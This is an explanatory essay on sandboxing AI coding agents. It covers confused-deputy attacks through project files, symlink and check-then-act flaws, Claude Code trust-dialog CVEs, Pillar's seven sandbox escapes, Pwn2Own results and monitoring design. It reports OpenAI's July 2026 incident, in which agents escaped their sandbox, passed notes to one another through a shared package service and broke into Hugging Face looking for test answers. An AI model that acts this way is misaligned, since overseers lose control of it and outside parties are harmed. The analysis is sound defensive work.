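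Some work needs broader access. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for realistic security tests because real attackers use the internet. That is a fair reason to permit particular connections, but not to leave every connection open. AISI used finer network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber tests. It will also require researchers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A coding agent seldom needs this realism, so a developer can usually start with no network and add a connection only when a task fails without it.

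## Project files that the host later trusts

An agent with no network connection and no secrets can still change the files in its workspace, because the developer wants it to. Programs outside the sandbox later read those files, and some of those programs run commands that the files contain. Harmful code can therefore affect the host without a container escape. It writes a command into a file that it has permission to change, and a trusted program on the host later runs that command.

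Suppose the agent works on the first project in a microVM with the network off, and one of the preloaded packages is poisoned. The package adds a line to the project's test script. The line can do little harm in the microVM, which has no keys and no connection. But when the developer later runs the script in an ordinary terminal on the laptop, the line runs under the developer's account, so it can read the SSH key and the other nine projects and send them anywhere.

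### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988) named this kind of problem in *The Confused Deputy*. He described a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could choose where the compiler saved debugging output, and one gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

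A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Every permission check in Hardy's example worked as designed, because the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. Hardy proposed combining the name of a resource with the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a file already opened with the customer's own permissions.

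On a developer's laptop, the deputy can be a code editor, Git or a test runner, each with ambient authority over everything the developer owns. A sandboxed agent can't start a program on the host, but it may be able to write a settings file that makes the editor start one. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) therefore include in the agent's blast radius everything it can write that the host later trusts. They work for Pillar Security, which sells software to monitor these handoffs from agent to host.

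### The gap between checking and acting

When a program checks a condition before acting on it, the check offers no protection if the condition can change in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, an agent might change a script after a developer has read and approved it but before it runs.

The gap can last for months. Rashidi describes authorisation that is "checked once and trusted forever" as a recurring fault in agent security. Tool servers are one example. Anthropic points out that a developer can inspect a locally installed tool and keep it at a fixed version, but the operator of a hosted tool can change it at any time after the developer approves it.

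Agents themselves also act on outdated information. *Mind the Gap*, a study that Rashidi surveys, tested this on 66 tasks. The researchers rewrote prompts, monitored for changes, and combined the check and the action into one tool. Together, these measures modestly reduced the share of runs with such a flaw, from 12% to 8%.

### Links inside a shared folder

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the kernel normally opens the file or folder at that path.

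A symbolic link can expose host files when a component on the host opens files for code in a virtual machine. Suppose the shared project folder contains a link to the developer's SSH key. The link is broken inside the virtual machine, where the key doesn't exist, but on the host it leads to the real key. If the component checks only whether the requested path begins with the project folder's name, it approves the request. The host's kernel then follows the link, and the component passes the key to the virtual machine.

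The component should therefore resolve every link to its final location before it approves a path, as Anthropic advises. It can then refuse the request if that location is outside the shared folder.

Even with the right order, there is a short gap between checking a file and opening it, when code in the virtual machine could replace an ordinary file with a link. Making the check part of opening the file is safer. On Linux, a program can have the kernel open a path only if every step of it stays beneath a chosen folder. This follows Hardy's principle, since the program gets a file it may use instead of a name that could later refer to a different file.

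### Opening a project

Coding agents commonly ask whether the user trusts a folder before they start work in it. Until the user answers, the agent should treat the folder's files as untrusted. But it needs its settings when it starts, and some of them are in that folder.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copies a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository contains a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up and ran the hook before it displayed the trust question.

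Anthropic doesn't give CVE numbers for the three reports, but two official records describe the same kind of flaw:

| | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen before the user trusted the folder | Claude Code could run code from the project | Claude Code could send data, including the user's Anthropic API key, to an attacker's server |
| Severity on the CVSS 4.0 scale | 8.7 out of 10 (high) | 5.3 out of 10 (medium) |
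| Published | 3 October 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Fixed in | Version 1.0.111 | Version 2.0.65 |

MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) describes the earlier flaw, which required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, a normal step in reviewing someone else's code. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) describes the later flaw, in which a project's settings could change where Claude Code sent its API requests. Claude Code contacted that address before it showed the trust question. Automatic updates delivered both fixes, so only people who update manually had to act. When the records appeared, CISA listed no known attacks that used either flaw.

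Rashidi gives different scores, 8.8 for the earlier flaw and 7.5 for the other. The earlier flaw's score differs because there are two versions of the scoring system. *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists 8.7 under version 4.0 and 8.8 under version 3. The 7.5 probably comes from the older version too. The medium rating in the official record reflects a limited loss of data, but someone with a stolen API key can at least run up charges on the owner's account.

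Claude Code's shell sandbox would probably not have stopped either attack, because hooks run outside it and the orchestrator sends API requests itself. Running all of Claude Code in a container would have confined the project's code. But the API key would have been in the container too, so preventing the leak would also have required a network rule that blocked the attacker's server.

A similar flaw involved Yarn, a package manager for JavaScript. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) explains that Claude Code checked which version of Yarn was installed before the user had said whether to trust the project. That check made Yarn load the project's configuration, which could contain code. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts this flaw among its three reports.

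Anthropic traces its three cases to Claude Code processing input from the folder before the user had decided whether to trust it. Rashidi compares the earlier CVE to a race between a check and an action, but an attacker didn't need lucky timing because the software always acted before checking. Anthropic fixed the problem by not reading project settings until the user accepts. It also advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from other programs on the same computer as cautiously as requests from the internet.

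Waiting for the answer protects users only until they say yes. A developer who wants an agent's help with a stranger's code will usually accept, since refusing means not using the agent. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) reports research by the security company Datadog on how a project the user has already trusted can run code before the user types a prompt. A trusted folder can also change after the developer approves it. For example, if an attacker compromises a colleague's account, the next update from the shared repository may add a new hook to the folder. The agent software could prevent this by recording which settings the user approved and asking again when they differ.

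### Seven flaws in coding tools

While the agent works, other programs on the host keep reading the workspace. An editor's extensions look for the project's copy of Python, check Git for changes and load the project's tasks, often without a click from the developer. Cohen and colleagues looked for ways in which a sandboxed agent could take advantage of this. They tested Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor for working with agents, and published seven cases in July 2026:

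| Product | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension outside the sandbox ran a copy of Python that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules that protected Git's settings by folder name missed settings in a folder with another name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hooks from a settings file in the workspace ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written into a settings file | Google lowered the severity |
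| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach the host's Docker service | Fixed |
| Codex | A list of safe commands checked a command's name but not its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed everything that its rules didn't forbid, and the rules had gaps | Google lowered the severity |

Ziv Karliner, Pillar's chief executive, wrote in a commentary for SC Media that the company's researchers presented seven case studies at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. These were presumably the same seven.

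In Cohen and colleagues' own grouping, four of the seven cases involve project files that work as code. In the Docker case, the trusted component is a service that receives requests directly, without a file in between. The last two cases in the table are mainly gaps in lists, much like the command denylists that Chen and Lin tested. The grouping supports a narrower claim than Cohen and colleagues' statement that in almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted component later used.

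The Cursor hook shows how hard it is to know which files matter. The hook was in a `.claude` folder, where Claude Code stores settings, but it still caused Cursor to run a command. A company that protected only Cursor's own settings files would have missed it.

Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem, but the vendors' responses support its findings. Five of the seven cases led to fixes, and OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw. Google accepted the two reports it received as valid but judged the flaws difficult to exploit, because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with planted instructions. Those conditions would make attacks less common, but they are a weak excuse for the sandbox's failure, because one of a sandbox's main purposes is to limit the damage after an agent has followed planted instructions.

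### Coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers win money for exploiting previously unknown flaws in widely used products. The Berlin event in May 2026 had a category for coding agents. According to Rashidi, an entry had to start from something the attacker controls, such as a repository or a web page, and work during ordinary use of the agent. Attacks that needed a mode without permission checks didn't count, and persuading a model to produce forbidden text counted only if the attack crossed a security boundary.

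Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), a review by the contest's organiser, reports that both attempts against Cursor succeeded. Five teams attacked Codex. Three succeeded with new flaws, one used a known flaw, and one failed.

Four teams attacked Claude Code at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, and at least three of them used flaws that someone had already reported. The organiser's results for the opening day list one that Anthropic knew about (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports two more on the last day. These attacks earned less or counted as duplicates, but they worked at the contest, so the flaws had not been fixed.

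Trend Micro can't describe the flaws until the vendors have had time to fix them, so it isn't clear how many involved project files. It names two common causes. Over the years, ordinary developer tools have gained powerful functions that become dangerous when an agent uses them, and agents ask users to accept risks that the users may not be able to judge. Both causes fit Pillar's findings and Anthropic's experience with approval prompts.

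The prizes allow a rough comparison with browsers, which have run hostile code in sandboxes for much longer. Childs reports that one team beat Codex with a single flaw and earned $40,000, while the winning attack on Microsoft Edge's sandbox combined four flaws and earned $175,000. Two results are too few to show that coding agents are easier to attack in general. The contest also doesn't measure how often real attackers succeed, because each team could prepare for a known target.

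### Running the code afterwards

After the agent finishes, someone runs what it wrote. Most projects contain files that run code, such as test scripts, build recipes and instructions a package manager follows during installation. The agent often has to edit these files to do its job, so a sandbox can't block changes to all of them.

Changes also spread beyond the laptop. NVIDIA warns that a harmful hook in a repository can affect everyone who copies it, including colleagues who have never used the agent that wrote the hook. A build server, which automatically compiles and tests each new version, may be the most valuable target. It often holds the credentials for publishing a release, and it may run new code before anyone has read it.

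Cohen and colleagues argue that handoffs are easier to monitor on a build server because each build step runs where an organisation can log it. On a laptop, a local program can pick up a changed file within microseconds, in the same user session and without any network traffic.

### Protecting configuration files

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to stop agents from writing to their own configuration files, including those in the workspace. The user should have to edit these files by hand, and no approval prompt should override the rule. This is stricter than what most products do, but it avoids approval fatigue.

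It is hard to decide which files to protect. A denylist of names can miss dangerous files. In Pillar's Git case, the settings still worked in a folder with another name. The changed copy of Python wouldn't look like a configuration file. Developers can reduce the risk by instead making the project read-only except for the folders that the task requires. An agent that fixes a failing test seldom needs to write outside the source and test folders.

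The rule also blocks some legitimate tasks, such as repairing a build recipe or setting up a new hook. In these cases, the agent can write the proposed settings to an ordinary text file, and the developer can copy them into place after reading them. This adds a minute to a task that most developers do rarely.

### Sandboxing the whole development tool

NVIDIA also recommends putting the entire development environment in the sandbox, including its hooks, tool servers and start-up scripts, and running them under a separate user account where possible. The editor's extensions can then do no more than the agent. If an extension runs a changed copy of Python, the harmful code stays in the same container or virtual machine.

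This is probably the best protection against the four cases in which files acted as code, because nobody has to predict which file a deputy will read. It works only if the developer never opens the shared folder in an editor on the host, since doing so even once to look at a file brings back a deputy with full permissions. The developer should also run the project's tests and programs inside the sandbox, not in a terminal on the host.

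The sandbox also has to contain everything the development tool needs, including any login that an extension uses, so it may hold more secrets than the agent alone requires. Some work also has to leave the sandbox eventually, such as a phone app that has to run on a phone or a finished website that has to go to a server.

### Reviewing what the agent changed

The developer can read the changes before code leaves the sandbox. This can work even against a determined agent. During AISI's tests, an agent pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer read the proposal and refused it.

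But a reviewer has to see all the changes, and Git's usual comparison leaves out Git's own settings and any files Git is set to ignore, which normally include a Python virtual environment. A developer who relied on that comparison would probably have missed the changed copy of Python in Pillar's case. The review should also happen somewhere that doesn't act on the files, such as the repository host's website, because opening the folder in an editor may be enough to start the harmful code.

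Subtle malicious code is harder to find because it can look like a common mistake, such as a missing check on who is making a request. In a hypothetical case, a careful reviewer catches 90% of such changes, and an attacker makes ten of them over a year. The chance that the reviewer misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reviewer who recognised one as an attack would look harder at the rest, so the estimate fits best when every change resembles an honest mistake.

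Coding agents make honest security errors often enough that a deliberate flaw can hide among them. Rashidi cites a benchmark of 105 programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects. The best combination of agent and model tested produced code that was both correct and secure in only 23.8% of cases. Rashidi concludes that the agents are wrong about security more often than they are right. The figure doesn't establish that, because some of the failures may have been secure code that didn't work. It still suggests that a reviewer can't assume an insecure line in an agent's code is a sign of an attack.

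### Building in a second isolated environment

A developer can also build and test the reviewed version in a fresh environment that the agent has never used. Starting from a new clone of the repository excludes files that Git ignores and any changes to the agent's local Git settings. A harmful build script can then damage only that environment, and it can't steal production credentials if the build doesn't need them and the developer leaves them out.

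The release should be a separate job that publishes the finished package from the build without running any of the project's scripts. The two jobs also shouldn't share a cache that the build can change, because that is how the attackers in the TanStack case got into the release job. This separation slows the build and adds a second set of dependencies to download or store, which matters more for a team that builds a hundred times a day than for one developer who releases monthly.

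A second environment protects the computers that build the program, but not the people who use it. A sandbox limits what code can do while it runs there and doesn't check whether the code is correct. For example, an agent could add a condition to a website's login page that accepts one secret password for every account. The code would read no forbidden file, contact no outside server and pass every existing test in both environments. Once the developer published the site, anyone who knew the password could log in as any customer. NVIDIA's guidance doesn't cover flawed or manipulated output of this kind and leaves it to the user.

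## Whether a sandbox is a security boundary

A security boundary is a line that hostile code should not be able to cross, and any crossing counts as a defect that somebody has to fix. A safeguard against accidents stops most mistakes, but its makers don't promise that it will hold against someone trying to defeat it.

A developer can judge a safeguard by how often it prevents harm in ordinary use, but should judge a security boundary by whether it withstands the best attack anyone can mount. The same sandbox may pass one test and fail the other, so knowing that an agent is sandboxed isn't enough to tell whether it can safely run untrusted code without supervision.

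### What vendors promise to defend

Microsoft publishes a list of the security boundaries in Windows that it has committed to defend. The list includes the Edge browser's sandbox and the separation between virtual machines. According to Threatpost's report on an early draft of Microsoft's policy for handling flaws, the company asks whether a flaw breaks a guarantee that a boundary or security feature is meant to provide, and whether the flaw is severe enough to fix.

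A Windows container can have its own kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor, or share the host's kernel, which Microsoft calls process isolation. According to Microsoft's container documentation, only hypervisor-isolated containers provide a security boundary. Microsoft accepts an escape from a process-isolated container as a bug only if a program without administrator rights gained access to the host.

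Vendors of coding agents are less explicit. Anthropic rates isolation as good for its sandbox runtime, dependent on the setup for Docker, and excellent for gVisor and virtual machines when set up correctly. These ratings compare technologies but don't commit Anthropic to fixing every escape. OpenAI paid a bounty for one of the flaws that Pillar Security reported, which suggests that it treats its sandbox as more than a convenience. By contrast, Claude Code's shell sandbox by default lets the model ask to rerun a blocked command outside it. Because a command that runs outside with the user's approval doesn't violate any guarantee, this default makes the sandbox closer to a safeguard against accidents than to a security boundary.

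Even a firm promise doesn't stop the first attacker who finds a flaw, and it covers only the protections specified. Microsoft promises that one virtual machine can't read or tamper with another's code and data, but code that deletes a remote database over a permitted connection doesn't break that promise.

### The argument for relying on a sandbox

The case for letting an agent run unattended in a sandbox rests on four premises:

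1. The policy covers every route out of the sandbox.
2. The software that enforces the policy withstands the code inside.
3. The policy grants only what the owner can afford to lose.
4. Nobody trusts what comes out of the sandbox without checking it.

If all four premises hold, the harm stays within limits the owner has accepted, whatever the code in the sandbox does. But an owner who is 95% sure of each premise should be only about 81% sure of all four, assuming the doubts are independent.

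Routes out of a sandbox are easy to overlook. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company hadn't enabled communication between agents in many of these environments. Lampson had described a similar channel in 1973. The best response is to remove shared services rather than try to predict every use of them. A sandbox with preloaded packages, no network and no folders shared with other sandboxes has few such routes. This setup suits an agent fixing a failing test, but not one that has to work with a live service.

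The kernel flaw Copy Fail is a counterexample to the premise about the software that enforces the sandbox, because it could be used to escape a container on a fully updated laptop. The best reply is to put a separate kernel between the agent and the host. This makes an escape much less likely but not impossible, which may be enough when the remaining risk is small compared with the other ways an agent can do harm.

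Owners can also misjudge what they have granted. Anthropic's allowlist for Claude Cowork permitted the company's own API, which turned out to let an attacker's account receive the user's files. Owners can grant narrower permissions, but they still have to know everything each one allows.

The premise about output fails when a developer runs a changed test script on the host, or when a program acts on project settings before the user has trusted them. It can also fail when the output goes to another agent. Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust a subagent's report more than a web page, even if the report repeats instructions that an attacker planted on that page. One remedy is for the subagent to return structured facts instead of free text. A field that can hold only "pass" or "fail" may be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction. Source code can't be reduced to such a field, so it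 still needs a review and a build in a separate environment.

The consequences depend on which assumption about the sandbox is false. If the sandbox leaves a route unblocked or the software enforcing it has a flaw, the harm may have no limit unless another barrier holds. If the policy is too permissive, the harm is still limited, but the limit is too high. If someone wrongly trusts the output, the harm comes later, perhaps after the developer has deleted the sandbox.

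### An inescapable sandbox with a production token

Suppose an engineer builds a sandbox that no code can escape. Its only outside connection is to the company that hosts a project's live system. A developer puts that project's production token in the sandbox because the agent needs it to manage the system. The agent then misunderstands a request and deletes the production database. No code escaped, so the sandbox has no defect for the engineer to fix.

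An ordinary container with no token and no network can be safer than the inescapable sandbox. In this invented example, the agent has a 1% chance each year of running a seriously harmful command in either one. In the inescapable sandbox, that command destroys a live system worth 100 units, so the expected loss is 1 unit a year. In the container, the command escapes 5% of the time and then destroys everything the developer has, worth 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 1% × 5% × 1,000, or 0.5 units a year. With these figures, the container is safer as long as harmful commands escape less than 10% of the time.

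Leaving the token out of the inescapable sandbox too would be safer than either setup, but that isn't possible if the task is to manage the live system. The remaining options are then a token with fewer permissions, a broker that refuses deletions, or a delay at the hosting company before a deletion takes effect.

The inescapable sandbox arguably did its job, which was to contain code, not to check requests to a permitted service. But if that is all "secure" means, an owner who knows only that the sandbox is secure doesn't know how much they could lose.

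### Barriers that fail together

Several barriers are better than one, but how much better depends on whether the same event can defeat them all. If an agent's code has to get past three barriers that each fail 5% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.05³ of cases, or 0.0125%.

If there is also a 2% chance of a common-cause failure, an event that defeats all three at once, the total chance becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05³, or about 2.01%. That is roughly 160 times the chance without it.

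| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| One barrier | 5% |
| Three independent barriers | 0.0125% |
| Three barriers with a 2% common cause | 2.01% |
| Four barriers with a 2% common cause | 2.00% |
| Three barriers with a 1% common cause | 1.01% |

Adding a fourth barrier hardly reduces the risk, while halving the chance of the common cause nearly halves it. Testing each barrier separately may not reveal the common cause, because a 2% chance of it raises each barrier's failure rate only from 5% to about 6.9%, and a tester could easily attribute that difference to chance.

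A single failure could defeat several layers of a coding agent's sandbox at once. Linux namespaces, seccomp and Landlock all depend on the same kernel. One administrator account may control both the virtual machines and the network rules around them. A hurried user can approve a command that skips both the file and network restrictions. A more independent set of barriers would combine a virtual machine on the laptop, a firewall on separate equipment that the laptop can't reconfigure, and limits that the hosting company enforces on the agent's token.

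### Repeated attempts

A barrier that almost always holds can still fail against an agent that keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SandboxEscapeBench, reports that many of its runs cost about $1. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost about $1,000.

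The formula may exaggerate the danger. Suppose one sandbox in 1,000 has a flaw that the agent can exploit every time, and the other 999 have none. One attempt on a randomly chosen sandbox has a 0.1% chance of success, and 1,000 attempts on that same sandbox have the same chance, because repeated attempts don't help if the sandbox has no flaw.

Real attempts probably fall between these cases. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, planted instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. If the 100 attempts had been independent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the rate would have been 9.5%. The published figures are too rounded to explain the difference, but a single-attempt test appears to be a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed with 100 attempts.

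Stopping the agent after a failed attempt can help more than strengthening the barrier. Suppose monitoring detects one in ten failed attempts, and somebody stops the agent as soon as one is detected. The agent's chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to about 1%. Making the barrier ten times as strong, without monitoring, would only reduce it to almost 10%.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

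In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox on 9 July. The company's network controls blocked one agent when it tried to reach the internet, but it then got through using a shared package service that had internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the test.

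Taking over the virtual machine may not have been necessary to reach the internet. Other agents had already reached a public website through the package service on 8 July, so stronger isolation around each sandbox would not have closed this route. The policy denied the agents direct internet access but connected them to a service that had it. Agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in that service.

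OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same login for the package service, and in June agents used it as a starting point to gain administrator rights there. In early July the company removed the login from new work and blocked the known route, but agents found other flaws within days. Separate logins might not have prevented the attack, but they would have made it easier to trace and contain.

The agents were also unusually persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes were among those 198. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. A coding agent can face a similar problem if a test fails because of a missing service that the agent has no permission to contact. The developer should make it acceptable for the agent to stop and report the problem.

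The incident doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way, because an internal research model trained for persistence drove most of the attack. In OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the instructions and software from its commercial products.

### Detection and response

OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents using the package service to pass messages and explore the network, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it.

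The company rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July hadn't understood that agents were communicating with each other or why it mattered. The technical controls had produced useful signals, but nobody had combined them and stopped the work.

The alert that exposed the attack came on 19 July, 11 days after agents regained internet access and three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in. It concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice if the agents had attacked only Hugging Face. Inside Hugging Face, the agents had gone from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

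OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging dangerous behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, which would have left enough time to act. But OpenAI has improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that they would catch a different kind of attack in time.

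An individual developer has no security team on duty at night, so part of the response has to be automatic. OpenAI is adding tripwires, decoys that raise an alarm when touched. A developer could do the same with a fake credentials file. Normal tasks give the agent no reason to open the file, so software outside the sandbox can stop the agent if it does. Stopping the agent at every refused network connection would be less practical, because ordinary programs often try to send usage statistics.

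The response to an attack also has to extend beyond the sandbox, because deleting the sandbox doesn't undo changes the agent made to other services. Agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control on 19 July. A developer who detects an attack should stop the agent, revoke every credential it could use, save the logs and check any service it could write to.

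### Competing explanations for sandbox failures

Anthropic has found that established isolation software held in its products while a proxy it built itself failed. The OpenAI case fits this pattern only partly. The escape went through the package service, and OpenAI doesn't blame the hypervisor, but that service was Artifactory, an established product from the software company JFrog. Anthropic trusts gVisor and seccomp because they have long withstood skilled attackers. Years of ordinary use aren't the same evidence, so a developer should look for software that was built to contain hostile code and has survived serious attempts to defeat it.

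Marchand and colleagues are right that Docker isn't sufficient by default and that containing a capable agent takes careful configuration. But their benchmark can't show how much protection a virtual machine or an alarm would add. After the incident, OpenAI required microVMs for all work in the affected research environment. It also blocked outgoing connections at first and eventually removed the package service, because a microVM doesn't control what a permitted service does.

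*The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. The shared login supports this view, as does the publicly known kernel flaw that agents exploited on one machine on 19 July. But the flaws in the package service were unknown, so nobody could have installed a fix for them. The piece also says the proxy that the agents got around was inside the sandbox, whereas OpenAI describes a shared service outside it.

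The configuration argument is stronger if good configuration includes planning for a service to fail. If the package service had been limited to a few registries, as GitLab advises, an agent that took it over could not have reached the rest of the internet.

OpenAI similarly recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" and is adding two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. The company has some incentive to emphasise its agents' skill over its own mistakes, although it admits that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Its recommendation is still sound, because the network controls that blocked one agent couldn't protect against a service that provided a way around them.

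It is harder to show that layers are independent than to count them. CrowdStrike, the security company that advised OpenAI after the incident, describes seven independent layers in *Secure Agent Harness Execution* and reports that none of its offensive agents has escaped. That record means little without the number of attempts. No escapes in 100 independent attempts would be consistent with a true escape rate of up to about 3%, while none in 10,000 would suggest a rate below about 0.03%. Even then, the result would apply only to the agents and attacks that CrowdStrike tried.

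### Comparing products by strength score

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project from 2026, tries to make products easier to compare. It divides protection into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of harmful actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4:

| Score | What enforces the restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
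| 0 | Nothing | Unrestricted network access |
| 1 | A rule that the code can get around | Proxy settings that a program can ignore |
| 2 | Separate software that an operator can reconfigure | An ordinary container |
| 3 | Kernel rules that nobody can loosen during the session | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | Hardware, or the absence of the protected resource | A microVM, or a sandbox with no network interface |

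Scoring each layer separately keeps a strong layer from hiding a weak one. For example, the cloud service E2B scores 4 for isolation because it uses Firecracker microVMs, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in environment variables. According to the project, a strong virtual machine gives a false sense of security if its network is open and its credentials are readable. An inescapable sandbox that contains a production token has the same weakness.

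The scores are less useful for ranking products that have no obvious gap, because they describe the type of enforcement, not how well a particular program implements it. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the full scoring guide, gives gVisor 3 for isolation, the same as a process restricted with seccomp or Landlock, although gVisor adds its own kernel. Anthropic instead puts gVisor in the same category as virtual machines. The guide also gives temporary session tokens the top score for credentials, even though code in the sandbox may be able to copy them and use them until they expire.

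Unknown flaws can also make a score too high. A proxy scores 2 if code inside the sandbox can't get around it. OpenAI's package service might have scored 2 before the incident, and the TechRadar piece gives the network layer that score. After agents got around the service, it would have scored 1 under the same definition, although the software hadn't changed.

A score may also describe a configuration that few people use. Under the guide's rules, a product with any built-in way to leave the sandbox can score at most 1. Claude Code has an option to retry commands outside the sandbox, yet it scores 3 for files and network, probably because the guide scores a product's strongest available settings and an administrator can turn that option off. A developer who keeps the default settings gets less protection than the score suggests.

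The guide uses layer scores to determine whether a product addresses a threat. For data theft, the file, network and credential layers must each score at least 2. The original Claude Cowork would apparently have qualified, because it exposed only selected folders, checked network destinations and kept the user's main credentials outside the virtual machine. But an attacker could still steal files through a permitted service.

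The guide scores a combination of products by taking the highest score in each layer. This is a quick way to find a tool that fills a gap, but it doesn't account for shared causes of failure. Two network barriers that each score 3 score 3 together, whether they are independent or rely on the same kernel. The method is also valid only if both products cover the same activity, which isn't true if one restricts only shell commands while a tool server runs outside it.

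The evidence for many scores is also limited. The guide calls scores based on documents or source code preliminary and warns against treating them as a security audit. It offers a program that checks the restrictions from inside a sandbox and can reveal whether code can bypass a proxy or read a credentials file. But the program can't detect monitoring on the host, may fail to recognise some virtual machines and doesn't search for unknown flaws. The project describes its first version as awaiting community review.

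The TechRadar piece identifies two further gaps. The taxonomy doesn't score what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen credentials. It scores how complete and tamper-resistant the logs are, but not how quickly anyone acts on them. It would be useful to add the time from an agent's first forbidden action to when a person or an automatic control stops it. A vendor could measure this by planting a decoy credential in a test sandbox, having an agent open it and timing the response.
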